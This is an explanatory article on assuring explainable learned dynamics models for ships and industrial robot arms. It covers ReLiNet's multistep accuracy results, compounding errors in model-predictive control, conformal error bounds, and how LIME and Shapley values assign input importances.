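# Assurance of explainable learned dynamics models for ships, industrial robots and other safety-critical machines

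## What is a learned dynamics model, and why should it explain itself?

A learned dynamics model is a mathematical model, fitted to recorded data, that predicts how a machine will move in response to commands. Engineers build such models for ships, aircraft, cars and robot arms, often so that a controller can compare the motions that different commands would produce. Some recent models also output how much each input contributed to each prediction. Their developers present this as a reason to trust the models in machines that can hurt people, but whether it is a good reason depends on what the numbers mean.

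A large ship takes minutes to turn onto a new course. It is slow to start turning, and it keeps swinging after the rudder has returned to the middle. The controller therefore needs a forecast of the ship's motion so that it can order opposite rudder well before the bow reaches the new heading.

Control engineers call the physical machine and its surroundings the plant, which here is the ship in its wind and waves. The state is the set of quantities that describe the plant's motion at one moment, such as forward speed, sideways speed, rate of turn and roll angle. A control input is a command or force applied to the plant, such as a rudder angle, a propeller speed or a robot arm's motor torque. A multistep prediction forecasts many successive states from one starting point without new measurements. Its horizon is the number of time steps it covers.

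Baier, Aspandi and Staab (2023), in *ReLiNet*, tested accuracy, stability and explanation together on a ship and an industrial robot arm. They write the prediction task as

ŷ(w+1 … w+h) = f( y(1 … w), u(1 … w), u(w+1 … w+h) )

where y stands for the outputs (the measured quantities that the model has to predict), u for the control inputs and ŷ for the predictions. The model f receives a window of w past outputs and inputs, plus the inputs planned for the next h steps. In their tests w and h are both 60. The ship data have one sample per second, so the model gets a minute of history and forecasts the next minute. The robot data have ten samples per second, and the same 60 steps cover six seconds.

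The arm model takes six motor torques and predicts six joint angles. The ship model takes a propeller speed, two rudder angles and the wind speed, and predicts four velocities, the roll angle and two components of the wind's angle of attack. Its control inputs include wind speed, even though a controller can't set it. The tests use recorded wind speeds for the whole horizon, but a controller at sea would have to guess them.

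Model-predictive control turns such forecasts into commands. At each step, the controller uses the model to simulate candidate rudder sequences from the latest measurements. It scores each predicted path against objectives such as heading, speed and minimal fuel consumption (Baier, Boukhers and Staab, 2021, *Hybrid Physics and Deep Learning Model for Interpretable Vehicle State Prediction*). It then picks the best sequence, applies only the first command and repeats the process with new measurements.

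Fresh measurements correct small errors from one round to the next, but within a round the errors build up because the model starts each step from its own previous forecast. The dangerous errors are those that make a bad manoeuvre look good, because the controller picks whichever manoeuvre looks best.

### Three ways to build the model

The oldest way is to write down the physics. For a ship, Baier, Boukhers and Staab use equations of motion developed by Fossen, whose core is Newton's second law:

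M · dv/dt = τ_control + τ_env − D(v)·v − C(v)·v − g(η)

Here v contains the ship's velocities, and η contains its position and attitude. M is mass and inertia, τ_control is the force from propellers and rudders, and τ_env is the force from the environment. D(v) describes damping by the water, C(v) contains the Coriolis and centripetal terms, and g(η) contains the restoring forces that bring a heeled ship upright. Every coefficient has a physical meaning, so an engineer can read the model term by term.

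Finding the coefficients is the hard part. Mass, inertia and geometry are easy to measure or approximate, but the effects of the water are not. A ship that speeds up must also accelerate some of the water around it, and *Combining First Principles and Neural Network Models for Interpretable, High-Precision Multi-Step Predictions*, the University of Stuttgart project behind this line of work, lists this "hydrodynamic mass" among the things that are hard, if not impossible, to measure. Damping changes with speed, and according to Baier, Boukhers and Staab, a vessel cannot measure the sea state while it operates.

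Naval engineers obtain hydrodynamic coefficients from theory, computer simulations of the flow, or captive tests, in which a mechanism moves a scale model through set motions while instruments record the forces. They can also simplify the dynamics model, for instance by assuming a constant speed, but then it is wrong at other speeds, and the error grows the further ahead it predicts.

Robot arms are also difficult to model completely. Textbook mechanics covers most of an arm's motion because its links are nearly rigid, but friction in the gears and bearings is harder to describe with an equation. A joint starting from rest meets a different resistance from one already moving, and the resistance changes with load, temperature, lubrication and wear. A friction formula that suits a cold arm may not suit the same arm once it warms up.

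The second way is to fit a neural network to records of the ship in operation. This requires little knowledge of hydrodynamics, and the data can come from cheap measurements taken during routine use. But the network's parameters, often many thousands of them, do not correspond to physical properties of the ship.

The network most often used here is a recurrent one, which processes a sequence one step at a time. At each step, it combines the current input with the hidden state, a list of numbers left from the previous step, to compute a new hidden state. A further layer then computes the prediction from the new hidden state. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers. Training adjusts the network until they help the forecast, so they can carry information that no sensor measures. Baier, Boukhers and Staab give the example of waves, which leave traces in the last minute of rolling that the hidden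 state can hold. Their network is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design with learned gates that set how much of the old state to keep at each step. A second LSTM first processes the recent measurements, so that the forecast does not start from a blank hidden state. This design makes the forecast more accurate but harder to explain, because influences on it can pass through numbers with no assigned meaning.

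A learned model does not have to be a neural network. In *Ship Model Identification Using Interpretable 4-DOF Maneuverability Models for River Combat Boat*, Contreras Montes, Lovo Ayala and colleagues (2025) fitted four simple models to simulated patrol-boat records. The simplest is a linear regression, with coefficients anyone can read, that predicts the boat's motion 15 seconds later from propeller speed, rudder angles and wind. It accounted for about 60 per cent of the variance. Some of the remaining variance is probably unexplained because the equation has no term for the boat's current motion.

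The third way is a hybrid model, which adds a learned correction to a physical or simple regression model. Its builders have to develop and train both parts, and the physical part keeps its meaning only while the correction stays small.

*Robust vessel maneuvering modelling using set-membership identification* (Dhyani, Tsolakis and colleagues) lists three sources of uncertainty for full-scale vessels: a model structure that does not match the ship, sensor noise and environmental disturbances. The choice of manoeuvres adds a fourth, because a fitted model also depends on what the ship did during recording. Shipbuilders test new ships with turning circles and zigzags, and *Data Augmentation Methods of Dynamic Model Identification for Harbor Maneuvers* (2023) notes that sideways velocity and rate of turn are strongly correlated in these tests. A model fitted to them may therefore be unable to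 separate the effects of the two.

### Predicting and acting

A learned dynamics model predicts how a machine will behave. It is easy to confuse with a learned controller, which takes in the situation and outputs a command, because both are often neural networks and both may be installed on the same ship's bridge.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning for Controlled Dynamic Systems* (2023), a doctoral thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, treats them as separate problems. For control, it uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for desired behaviour, to train agents to steer ships along a path and avoid collisions. The agents still collided on rare occasions. The thesis addresses this problem with a safety filter for the small ferry milliAmpere, which makes the smallest change to the controller's proposed command that keeps the ferry within its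 safety limits. The filter has to predict the ferry's motion to find that change, so a safety guarantee for a learned controller can depend on a dynamics model.

Explaining a controller means saying why it took an action, such as turning to starboard. Researchers at Osaka Metropolitan University have built a ship-navigation system that gives this kind of explanation. It quantifies the collision risk from other vessels and explains the basis of its decisions and the intention behind them. Explaining a dynamics model instead means saying why it forecasts a certain rate of turn twenty seconds after a certain rudder order.

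With model-predictive control, explaining the model's forecast only partly explains the controller's command, which also depends on the objectives, the limits and the candidate command sequences the controller tried. For example, if a ship is burning extra fuel to arrive early because of a weight someone set in the objective, a complete explanation of the forecast could still leave the captain without knowing why.

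### Who wants an explanation

Developers want explanations to help them find faults. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) gives their main motive as quality assurance, which covers testing, debugging and evaluation. An explanation of a dynamics model can give an input a stated importance, a number for its contribution to a prediction. This number can point to the input behind a poor forecast. It can also expose data leakage, where the model was trained on information it will lack in use. Baier and colleagues mention both uses. A developer has time, can rerun the model, and loses little if an explanation is misleading.

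An assessor judges someone else's evidence on behalf of an authority, an insurer or a customer. Baier, Boukhers and Staab wrote their paper partly for assessors. In 2021 they expected certification bodies to refuse, at least for the time being, to license plain neural networks in autonomous vehicles, and they offered an interpretable model as a step towards certification. The assessor has to decide whether the explanation supports a claim about safety. A plausible-looking chart doesn't help with that unless the assessor also knows how the developer computed it and what would have made it look different.

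The operator, on board or in a control centre ashore, has to decide whether to intervene. Veitch and Alsos (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Marine Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, describe this work as time-critical, with direct consequences for the crew. They say operators need to know the vessel's current state and intention, the boundary between human and machine control, and when to step in. They also say people can use such a system successfully without knowing its inner workings.

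A list of importances is a poor explanation for an operator who has only seconds to read it. In the robot-arm tests of Baier and colleagues, a single prediction has 6,480 importances, many equal to zero. A developer can sort through such a list in an afternoon. Veitch and Alsos also include passengers and other vessels among their groups, but not assessors.

Glomsrud and colleagues argue that trustworthy AI is a broader concept than explainable AI, and that trustworthiness depends on matching the right types of explanation to the needs of different users. Their 2019 seminar paper, *Trustworthy versus Explainable AI in Autonomous Vessels*, was published in the *Proceedings of the International Seminar on Safety and Security of Autonomous Vessels* (2020), and this account of it follows the summary by Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf (2025) in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*. On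 this view, it makes little sense to call a model "explainable" without saying to whom and for what.

### Three claims to keep apart

Assurance means grounds for justified confidence that a claim about a system is true. Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a system meets stated requirements. A developer may have good grounds for confidence that no authority has yet examined, and a certificate gives little assurance if the requirements behind it are weak.

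Assurance can also become outdated. DNV (2026), a Norwegian assurance and risk management company, argues that one-time assurance is insufficient for AI because AI does not operate as a fixed, predictable component. A dynamics model is fairly fixed if its parameters do not change after training, but the machine it models changes as weed grows on the hull, cargo varies between voyages and gears wear.

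Assurance of a model that explains its predictions has to deal with three separate claims, which an example from Baier and colleagues illustrates. Their model predicts that the first joint of a robot arm will be at 21.25 degrees at the end of the horizon. The explanation breaks this angle into contributions. The largest contribution from any torque is 11.6 degrees, from the first motor in the last time step.

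- The prediction is right if the joint really ends up near 21.25 degrees. A measurement of the angle settles that.
- The account of the model is right if the model really computed its answer from those contributions. Arithmetic settles that, and nobody needs a robot to do it.
- The account of the plant is right if the torque really has that effect on the arm. To find out, someone has to change the torque on the arm and see what the joint does.

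Baier and colleagues find that the first motor has the largest influence on the first joint, as one would expect of the real arm, and take this as a sign that the model has learned physically plausible behaviour. This step from the second claim towards the third rests on one printed prediction and on an expectation that many wrong models would also meet. Their ship data cannot support the third claim because the records come from a simulator, so even a perfect match would give a correct account only of the simulator.

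A model can satisfy the first two claims and fail the third. Suppose that the force turning a ship depends on its sideways velocity v and its rate of turn r, and that v happens to be twice r, in the sensors' units, in every recorded manoeuvre. One model computes the force as 3v + 4r, and another as 5v. Both give 10r on every record, so they are equally accurate, and an explanation can correctly report the coefficients of either. If a tug then pushes the ship sideways without turning it, r is zero, and the first model gives 3v while the second gives 5v. At least one of them is wrong about the ship, but we cannot tell which from the old records, however many hours they cover.

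## How accurate must the predictions be, and how is that shown?

Developers can check a single forecast by measuring the result, but a controller uses thousands of forecasts, many for manoeuvres that nobody has recorded. They therefore run the model on test records and report its average error. That average can be misleading if the controller uses forecasts that extend further ahead than those tested, or that cover manoeuvres unlike those in the records.

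### How errors compound

A model that predicts one step at a time has to run 60 times to reach step 60, each time starting from its own last forecast. Suppose that every run adds a new error d, while the dynamics multiply any error already in the state by a factor a. The error after h steps is then

error(h) = d · (1 + a + a² + … + a^(h−1))

A one-step test measures only d, the error the model adds at each step. The total error over many steps also depends on a, the factor by which each step multiplies the existing error. Suppose d is the same at every step. If a is 0.9, old errors fade and the total never reaches 10d. If a is 1, they persist, and the total after 60 steps is 60d. If a is 1.1, they grow, and the total after 60 steps is about 3,000d.

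A ship's heading behaves as if a were 1, because the water does not push a ship back to its old course. Suppose a model overestimates the rate of turn by a steady 0.1 degrees per second. After a minute, its predicted heading is wrong by 6 degrees. If the ship is moving at 8 metres per second, its predicted position is about 25 metres too far to one side.

Some model designs make compounding errors worse. Baier and colleagues tested a model called k-LinReg, which switches between several linear equations depending on the state. Once the predicted state is wrong, the model is more likely to switch to the wrong equation, which makes the next prediction worse. On the ship data, its normalised error rose from 0.19 at one step to about 177 at sixty steps, compared with about 1 for always predicting the average.

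The quickest way to train a recurrent model is to give it the true previous state at every step. *Dynamical System Simulation with Attention and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Fañanás-Anaya, López-Nicolás and Sagüés (2025), reports that this in effect trains the model for single-step prediction, and that its error grows greatly over long horizons. Their method instead feeds the model its own predictions during training, which takes longer but matches how the model will run. Another option is to fit a separate model for each horizon, so that one model predicts step 60 directly, for example. *On multi-step prediction models for receding horizon control*, by Terzi, Fagiano and colleagues (2018), shows that for linear systems this gives tighter guaranteed error bounds than repeating a one-step model.

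### A common scale for errors

Joint angles, speeds and roll rates have different units, so their errors cannot simply be averaged. The usual solution is the normalised root mean squared error (NRMSE), which Baier and colleagues define as

NRMSE = (1/o) · Σⱼ √( (1/(n·h)) · Σᵢ Σₜ (y − ŷ)² / σⱼ² )

Here o is the number of outputs, n the number of test sequences and h the horizon. For each output j, the formula averages the squared error over all sequences i and time steps t, divides by the output's variance σⱼ² in the test data and takes the square root. It then averages the results over the outputs. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that always predicts each output's average scores about 1.

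No single NRMSE threshold suits every machine, because the score does not measure error as a distance. If the angles of a robot joint had a standard deviation of 20 degrees, an NRMSE of 0.565 would mean a typical error of about 11 degrees. On an arm with a reach of 2.5 metres, that could put the tip half a metre from its predicted position, which might be acceptable in an empty cell but would be a serious problem next to a person.

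### The ship and the robot arm

These tests use a simulated ship. For *A Simulated 4-DOF Ship Motion Dataset for System Identification under Environmental Disturbances*, Baier and Staab (2022) simulated a patrol ship for 125 separate hours of random manoeuvres in various sea states, sampled once per second, which gives 450,000 time steps. The dataset splits the 96 hours of routine operation into training (60 per cent), validation (10 per cent) and testing (30 per cent). The other 29 hours, or 104,400 steps, are out-of-distribution data, from conditions or manoeuvres unlike those in training, and are used only for testing.

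*Dataset and Baseline for an Industrial Robot Identification Benchmark* (Weigand, Götz and colleagues, 2022) provides recordings from a real KUKA industrial robot arm that weighs 1,120 kilograms and can carry 300. The arm followed 36 planned paths twice each, at about a minute per run. This gave about 73 minutes of data, or some 43,600 steps at ten samples per second. Three of the paths, six minutes of data in all, are for testing.

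Two details of the arm data affect what they can show. A feedback controller drove the arm throughout, so the recorded torques include that controller's corrections. The team also smoothed the measurements with a filter that runs forwards and backwards over the record, so each smoothed value depends partly on later measurements, which a controller running in real time would not have.

Baier and colleagues compared four models besides k-LinReg. QLag is a regression on recent outputs and control inputs, with squared terms for the inputs. The LSTM is an ordinary recurrent network. ReLiNet, their explainable model, uses a recurrent network to produce a new linear equation for every time step. StableReLiNet is a version of ReLiNet with guaranteed exponential stability. The table gives their NRMSE at each horizon.

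| Data | Model | 1 step | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship, routine | QLag | 0.054 | 0.152 | 0.199 | 0.235 | 0.267 |
| | LSTM | 0.127 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.200 | 0.208 |
| | ReLiNet | 0.090 | 0.164 | 0.188 | 0.203 | 0.216 |
| | StableReLiNet | 0.092 | 0.183 | 0.200 | 0.210 | 0.220 |
| Ship, out-of-distribution | QLag | 0.157 | 0.286 | 0.360 | 0.423 | 0.475 |
| | LSTM | 0.271 | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.342 | 0.354 |
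| | ReLiNet | 0.240 | 0.287 | 0.291 | 0.301 | 0.319 |
| | StableReLiNet | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.342 | 0.356 | 0.369 |
| Robot arm | QLag | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.206 | 0.493 | 0.808 |
| | LSTM | 0.068 | 0.178 | 0.283 | 0.364 | 0.409 |
| | ReLiNet | 0.076 | 0.355 | 0.464 | 0.528 | 0.565 |
| | StableReLiNet | 0.038 | 0.262 | 0.400 | 0.543 | 0.548 |

On the robot, QLag's error one step ahead is less than a tenth of the LSTM's, so a developer who tested only one step ahead would choose QLag. It is still the best of the four at 30 steps, or three seconds, but at 60 steps it is the worst, with about twice the LSTM's error. A test therefore has to cover the whole horizon the controller will use.

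One-step prediction is easy here because the arm moves slowly and successive angles barely differ. *An L-BFGS-B approach for linear and nonlinear system identification* (2024) uses the same data and describes the data as slightly over-sampled for this reason. If a joint swings back and forth once every ten seconds, repeating its last measured angle, without any model, gives a one-step NRMSE of about 0.06, which is close to the LSTM's score.

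The 60-step figures also somewhat understate each model's error late in the prediction, because they average over all the steps from 1 to 60. Together, the 45-step and 60-step figures imply that the robot error over the last 15 steps was roughly 0.5 for the LSTM, 0.7 for ReLiNet and 1.4 for QLag. These estimates are approximate because they treat the six joints as one. If a manoeuvre is most dangerous at its end, an assessor should ask for the error at each step.

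On the out-of-distribution ship data, ReLiNet has the lowest error at 60 steps, 0.319 against 0.354 for the LSTM, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap. Baier and colleagues take this as evidence that ReLiNet can deal with unfamiliar data, but its error is still about 50 per cent higher than on routine data. On the robot, they call its results "slightly worse" than the LSTM's, which understates the difference, since its error at 60 steps is 38 per cent higher.

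Baier and colleagues trained and tested each model ten times and calculated the confidence intervals from those repetitions. The intervals show how much the scores depend on chance in training, but not how they would change on another ship or on robot paths other than the three in the test set. The researchers also did not run a controller on any of the models. Each model only had to predict the effects of commands already in the records.

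### Newer results and real machines

Fañanás-Anaya and colleagues have since reported much lower errors on the same robot data. Their best network combines an LSTM with an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give different past inputs and states. Starting from a single known position, it predicted all 3,635 steps of the test data, about six minutes of motion, with an NRMSE of 0.125. The weakest network they tried scored 0.158. Their version of the NRMSE averages over the joints before taking the root, so their scores are at least as high as the formula above would give.

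ReLiNet's error on the arm is therefore more than four times as high, even though its forecast is far shorter. Fañanás-Anaya and colleagues credit their training method, which ran the networks on their own predictions for 600 steps at a time. Baier and colleagues also trained ReLiNet on multistep errors, so the network design probably matters as well. It is unclear how much of the gap is due to ReLiNet's linear equations and how much could be removed by better training.

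Hybrid models, which combine physics with learning, can also improve accuracy. *Physics-Guided Recurrent State-Space Neural Networks for Multi-Step Prediction* (Li, Seth and Kok, 2026) reports that its hybrid model outperformed purely learned and purely physical models on systems including a robotic arm, even with limited training data.

Prediction error also grows with the horizon for heavier machines. *Data-Driven Multi-step Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Industrial Heavy Load Hydraulic Robot* (2024) reports errors at several horizons for a simulated hydraulic arm. For the swing joint, the error was 0.000054 radians over 5 steps and 0.00088 over 20, so a horizon four times as long gave an error about 16 times as large. These errors are tiny, and the control method was then tested on a real 22-ton excavator.

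Ship models are harder to rank, because each team uses its own vessel, manoeuvres and measures:

- *Learning Nonlinear Dynamics of Ocean Surface Vessel With Multistep Constraints* (2024) reports extensive full-scale trials in the open sea. Its neural network predicted velocities and positions over several steps more accurately than earlier learned models.
- *Interpretable Data-Driven Ship Dynamics Model* (2025) fits the parameters of a physical model to synthetic data for two ships. Depending on the ship and the measure, this improved accuracy by 32 to 58 per cent on average, but the gain on individual manoeuvres ranged from 22.5 to 76 per cent.

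The best learned models can predict minutes of slow movement by a real industrial arm, and they have worked on full-scale ships. Neither ship result shows whether ReLiNet would keep its advantage on out-of-distribution data from a real vessel.

### Why an accurate model can still give poor control

A model-predictive controller picks the candidate plan with the best forecast, so it is likely to pick one whose forecast is too optimistic. Suppose 100 candidates would all actually score 10, where lower is better, and the model's forecasts of the score have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average about zero over the 100 candidates. But the lowest forecast will typically be about 7.5, and the controller picks that candidate purely because of its error.

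In practice, the model's errors are similar for similar commands, so the effect is usually smaller than in this example. It still matters for safety because, when the model predicts the distance to a quay, the chosen manoeuvre is likely to be one for which it overestimates that distance.

Reinforcement learning researchers call a related problem objective mismatch. Training makes a model accurate on average, but a controller's success depends on the model's accuracy about the choices that decide the task. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) trained 1,000 models of a simulated cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running figure. They compared each model's likelihood, which is higher when the model gives more probability to what happened next, with the reward a controller earned using that model. Models with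 a higher likelihood on records of expert performance tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on data from the whole range of possible states.

They then tried to make a good model worse for control without lowering its likelihood, the measure of its accuracy. The controller had earned a reward of 176 using the original model of a cart. They altered only the model's last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, using an automatic search for changes that lowered the reward, with a large penalty for any drop in likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood slightly improved. The two models led to similar planned commands except at one moment, where a small change in the model had a large effect on the outcome. The result shows that a good accuracy score cannot rule out a model that controls poorly, but because the attack was deliberate,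 it does not show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. A survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the chosen actions. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little sign of this mismatch on a simulated two-link pendulum, where predicted and actual rewards were close. It suggests that the short horizon helped, and that replanning at every step may have compensated for model errors.

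Work on road vehicles supports the point about replanning. In *High-Speed Forward and Reverse Tractor-Trailer Driving with Learned Vehicle Dynamics* (2026), a learned model predicted the angle between tractor and trailer with large errors late in a five-second forecast when the vehicle was reversing, yet the controller still tracked its path. *DynSSM* (2026) reports faster simulated laps with a learned model that did not have the lowest prediction error on every measure. A model can therefore be good enough for control despite large errors late in the forecast, and small average errors do not guarantee that a model is adequate.

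The obvious remedy is to test the model with the controller that will use it. *CAPE* (2026) does this for several controllers and three learned car models, but it also uses a learned model to simulate the car. If a controller plans with the same model that simulates the car, there is no model error for it to exploit. The paper includes further tests that separate the two roles. Tests supporting a safety claim should use the real vehicle, or at least a simulator that the model's developers did not fit to the same data.

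Training can also concentrate on the states that matter for the task. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to data near the best path, and this improved results when data were scarce. They point out that this weighting is impractical when nobody knows the best path in advance.

### From an average error to an error bound

An assessor usually needs a bound on the prediction error and an estimate of how often errors will exceed it. Conformal prediction gives both using only a list of past errors. It works with any model, including a neural network that nobody can interpret, but the bound will be wide if the model predicts poorly.

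Take a finished model and 99 new runs that played no part in its training. For each run, record one number, such as the largest error in the predicted position at any step of the horizon. Then sort the 99 numbers from smallest to largest. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) gives the rule for choosing the bound:

rank = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

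where n is the number of runs, α is the acceptable failure rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 runs and a failure rate of 5 per cent, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error.

This works because, if a future run is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are sorted. It therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95, and so no larger than the bound. Formally, the runs must be exchangeable, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same when the order of the runs changes.

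The developer can now compare the bound with the room available. If the bound is 10 metres and the controller always plans to stay 15 metres from the quay, the model is accurate enough for that use in at least 95 per cent of runs. The same model might not be accurate enough in a narrower harbour.

But the 95 per cent is an average over all kinds of runs. If one run in twenty takes place in a storm, the bound could fail in every storm and still meet its guarantee. Stricter guarantees need many more runs. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most one in a thousand takes at least 999. Successive minutes of one voyage share the same weather and cargo, so they do not count as separate runs. By this standard, the 29 out-of-distribution hours in the ship data are only just enough for a 95 per cent bound, which would be the largest error observed. The robot's six test runs are too few for any such bound.

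A new controller breaks the exchangeability condition. The 99 runs show the model's errors under the old controller. The new one orders different manoeuvres and takes the ship into different states, where the errors may be larger. Even using the bound can cause this problem, because a controller that keeps further from the quay to allow for errors will steer differently. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) raises this objection to earlier claims that the safety guarantee still holds when conformal bounds are built into a controller. It proposes changing the controller in stages and limiting how much the model error can grow at each stage.

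*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* divides the possible states into regions and widens the bound in each to allow for the change of controller. This assumes that the new controller changes only which states occur, not how wrong the model is in a given state. The assumption would fail for a ship whose hull has become fouled since the calibration runs, because the model's errors would change even in familiar states.

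A simpler approach is to finish the controller first, run it on the real machine under supervision, and calculate the bound from those runs. Any later change to the controller requires new runs. *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2026) partly takes this approach. It bounds the tracking error of the whole system with the controller running, and includes tests on hardware.

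Developers can also watch for unfamiliar conditions while the machine is in use. Adaptive versions of conformal prediction adjust the bound as new errors come in, but they can react to a large error only after it has happened. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) uses ReLiNet in a digital twin, a software copy of the vessel that predicts its next states. The twin helps to detect when the vessel's behaviour no longer resembles the training data.

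## How are importances computed for a prediction?

An error bound limits how wrong a forecast can be, but it does not show which inputs produced the forecast. To find out, a developer can change a finished model's inputs and record how its predictions change, as the widely used explanation methods LIME and SHAP do. Alternatively, the developer can build a model whose arithmetic splits into one part per input, as ReLiNet's does.

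A toy model makes it easier to compare them. It predicts a ship's rate of turn in degrees per second:

rate of turn = 0.01 × speed × rudder angle

At a speed of 8 metres per second and a rudder angle of 10 degrees, the model predicts a turn rate of 0.8 degrees per second. There is no obvious way to divide this rate between speed and rudder angle, because the ship would not turn if either were zero.

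### LIME: a straight-line fit around one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It needs no access to the model's internals, only the ability to run it. It explains one prediction in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the predictions.
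3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original input.
4. Fit a linear model with few terms to the weighted results, and read its coefficients as importances.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the model to explain and z is an altered copy. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of inputs in the explanation. They select those inputs with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fit their coefficients by least squares.

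The original examples for LIME are texts and images, which are altered by deleting words or greying out patches. For a ship, the altered copies can have slightly different speeds and rudder angles. LIME would fit the toy model around 8 metres per second and 10 degrees with coefficients of 0.1 for speed and 0.08 for rudder angle. Multiplying each coefficient by its input gives contributions of 0.8 each. The linear fit also has a constant of −0.8, so the total is still 0.8.

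The result depends on σ if the model is curved. If a rudder's effect levels off at large angles, for example, copies close to 10 degrees would give a steep slope, while copies spread out to 35 degrees would give a shallower one. Random sampling can also change the coefficients from run to run. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook such sources of uncertainty in LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no linear explanation that fits a model that is strongly curved even close to the input. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user.

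LIME can expose faults that an accuracy score does not show. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. The explanation of the program's prediction for one message gave weight to words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. The word appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, 99 per cent of them in the same class. A person recognised the fault because they already knew the word should not matter.

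The method is harder to use on a multistep forecast. The robot model of Baier and colleagues takes 1,080 inputs: six angles and six torques for each of 60 past steps, and six planned torques for each of the next 60. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds, using 5,000 altered copies. For the robot model, 5,000 copies would be fewer than five per input, and each copy would need a full 60-step forecast.

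Many of the copies would also be physically impossible. If LIME changes a single rudder reading, the copy may show the rudder jumping 20 degrees and back within two seconds. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022) warns that explanations based on unrealistic samples use predictions that do not fairly represent the model.

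### Shapley values: dividing up the difference from an average

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations). It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and they share the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. The rule adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each input the average change it causes when it joins:

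φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of input i and n is the number of inputs. S ranges over every set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the n inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

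For the toy model, suppose that speed averages 5 metres per second in the records, the rudder angle averages zero, and the two vary independently.

| Known inputs | Expected rate of turn |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01 × 5 × 0 = 0 |
| Speed | 0.01 × 8 × 0 = 0 |
| Rudder | 0.01 × 5 × 10 = 0.5 |
| Speed and rudder | 0.01 × 8 × 10 = 0.8 |

If the rudder joins first, it adds 0.5 and speed then adds 0.3. If speed joins first, it adds nothing and the rudder then adds 0.8. The rudder's Shapley value is therefore (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65, and speed's is (0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.15.

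LIME gives speed and rudder equal contributions, while SHAP gives the rudder more than four times as much as speed. Neither result is wrong, because LIME's coefficients describe the effect of small changes around the present speed and rudder angle, whereas Shapley values compare the present situation with the average one. An assessor who reads that the rudder contributed 0.65 therefore needs to know what the comparison was.

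Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive explanation with three properties. The baseline and the values add up to the prediction, an absent input gets zero, and an input's value never falls when the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs. The proof shows how to divide the prediction for a given definition of v(S), but leaves the choice of definition open.

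Computing v(S) requires removing inputs, but a network built for 1,080 numbers can't run on 1,079. One solution is to train a new model for every set of inputs, which is infeasible for a large network. SHAP instead averages the model's predictions over the values that the missing inputs might have, given the known ones. A common shortcut ignores how the missing inputs depend on the known ones and draws the missing values from the whole dataset.

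That shortcut can greatly change the importances. The earlier model computes a ship's turning force as 5v, and in its records the sideways velocity v is always twice the rate of turn r. If both average zero, and v is now 2 and r is 1, the predicted force is 10. With the shortcut, v gets all 10 and r gets nothing, because the model doesn't use r. Without it, each gets 5, because knowing r is enough to determine v. Gjærum and colleagues note that inputs in robotic systems are often not independent, so the choice matters in practice.

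The other problem is the amount of computation. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ sets, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and about 10³²⁵ for the robot model's 1,080. Beechey and Şimşek (2025) point out in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* that each set also needs its own average. In practice, developers estimate the values from a sample of the sets.

Kernel SHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, does this with a regression much like LIME's. It switches inputs on and off and gives each set S the weight

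π(S) = (n − 1) / ( C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) )

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With four inputs, a set of one or three gets a weight of 0.25, and a set of two gets 0.125. With these weights, and all possible sets included, the regression's coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. LIME's usual weights do not have this property.

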